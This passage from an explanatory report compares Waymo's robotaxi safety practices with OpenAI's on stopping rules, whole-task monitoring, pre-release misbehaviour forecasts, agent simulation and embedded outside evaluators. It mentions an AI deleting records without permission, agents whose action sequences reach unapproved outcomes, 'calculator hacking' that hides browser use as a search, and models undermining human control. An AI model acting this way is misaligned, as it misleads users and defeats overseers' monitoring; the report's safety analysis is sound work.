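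An operator that relied on crash counts alone would therefore let a large loss of safety continue for some time. It also needs rules for single wrong responses, such as driving past a stopped school bus or deleting a customer's records without permission. Every car on the same release probably has the same fault, so one such error can justify a pause even if nobody was hurt. California's freeway order came after the operator's own corrections failed to end a run of such errors.

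A rule should also specify what the operator will do and what evidence it needs to resume. An operator might suspend school-hour service after a violation and resume only when the corrected software has passed tests with unfamiliar buses and streets. Without a rule, staff have to decide while customers are waiting and after the company has spent heavily on the launch.

Someone must have the authority to enforce a stopping rule. At OpenAI, a safety committee that answers to the company's nonprofit can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays, according to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026). This power is valuable, but developers still need to agree beforehand on what should trigger a delay.

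### Watching for failures

Monitoring should include near misses, requests for help and staff interventions, since these are much more common than serious harm. It should also cover situations where nobody is likely to complain, for example by reviewing a random sample of encounters with school buses in cities where the buses, unlike Austin's, have no cameras.

Agents need monitoring over whole tasks. With OpenAI's long-running model, each action could look acceptable even when the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A monitor that judges one action at a time will miss this, so OpenAI's new monitor reviews the sequence as it develops.

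A system's failure rate can change even when the system stays the same, because its users change. When Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour over time, the typical variation while one model was in use was greater than the variation between successive models. Changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Still, the operator can't assume that the failure rate will stay low after the first good month.

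### What an update does to the old record

Reimer points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its present system may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles. Miles recorded before an update should therefore have a weight between 0 and 1, just as earlier miles do when Waymo enters a new city.

Waymo defends combining all its releases on the grounds that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, that smaller groups would give less certain results, and that studies of other safety technology often combine several manufacturers. The first point is a strong one, since about 48% of Waymo's miles date from December 2025 or later by the earlier estimate. Pooling is also the right way to find out whether the service has injured fewer people so far. It is a weaker guide to the next release, as the August 2025 fault with school buses showed. Waymo relies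 on its separate review of each release to assess the next one.

OpenAI has a method for checking a new model before it replaces an old one. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations, remove the old model's latest answer and have the new model write another. They count each kind of misbehaviour in the new answers, predict how often it will occur after release, and later compare the prediction with real use. This method tests a changed system in the same environment, whereas an expansion moves the same system into a new environment.

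They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. In the 13 comparisons where a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Those rates were thus quite informative about behaviour that had hardly changed. The forecasts did better than that assumption for the behaviours that changed most, which operators most need to know about.

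The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents the work as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. An operator could use such forecasts in its stopping rules, for example by pausing if a serious behaviour is three times as common as predicted.

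Forecasts also became less accurate when they were based on conversations from another setting. Across the recent models, forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough for outside researchers to roughly check a company's claims.

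Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change files and contact other services. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When this simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick the real session did little better than chance. Developers can use this method to test a new agent without giving it access to live systems. But the sessions came from work that agents were already doing, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show robustness to a sudden expansion in what models can do. The method is therefore much better suited to testing an update than a first move from chat to tools.

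### What AI developers do now

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before each move. During research, the most capable models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI adds alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse when the public does. These measures provide for expansion in stages, much of the monitoring and a fast way to stop, but OpenAI still needs rules for when to order a stop.

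A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, could connect these stages to a specific claim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that companies should document safety this way before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called fully rigorous safety cases an aspiration because each increase in ability brings new complications.

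Outside evaluators can check whether a company follows its procedure. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

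Their work at OpenAI is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, tests and staff use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

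| Practice | Steps of the procedure it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release | 4, much of 6 and part of 5 | The company judges its own evidence |
| OpenAI's simulated releases | 7 and part of 3 | New kinds of use |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Checks on 3 and 6 | Covers only attempts to undermine control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Checks on 3 | Lasts six weeks |
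| METR at Anthropic | Could check any step | Depends on what its staff choose to examine |

These practices don't complete the first two steps for a business that connects a model to its own files and customers. The developer doesn't know which of the business's records are sensitive or which errors the business could reverse. Waymo reviews most of its acceptance criteria again for each location, but a language-model developer can't do the same for every customer. The business therefore has to state its claim, list its changes and run a pilot itself, even if the model has an excellent record elsewhere.
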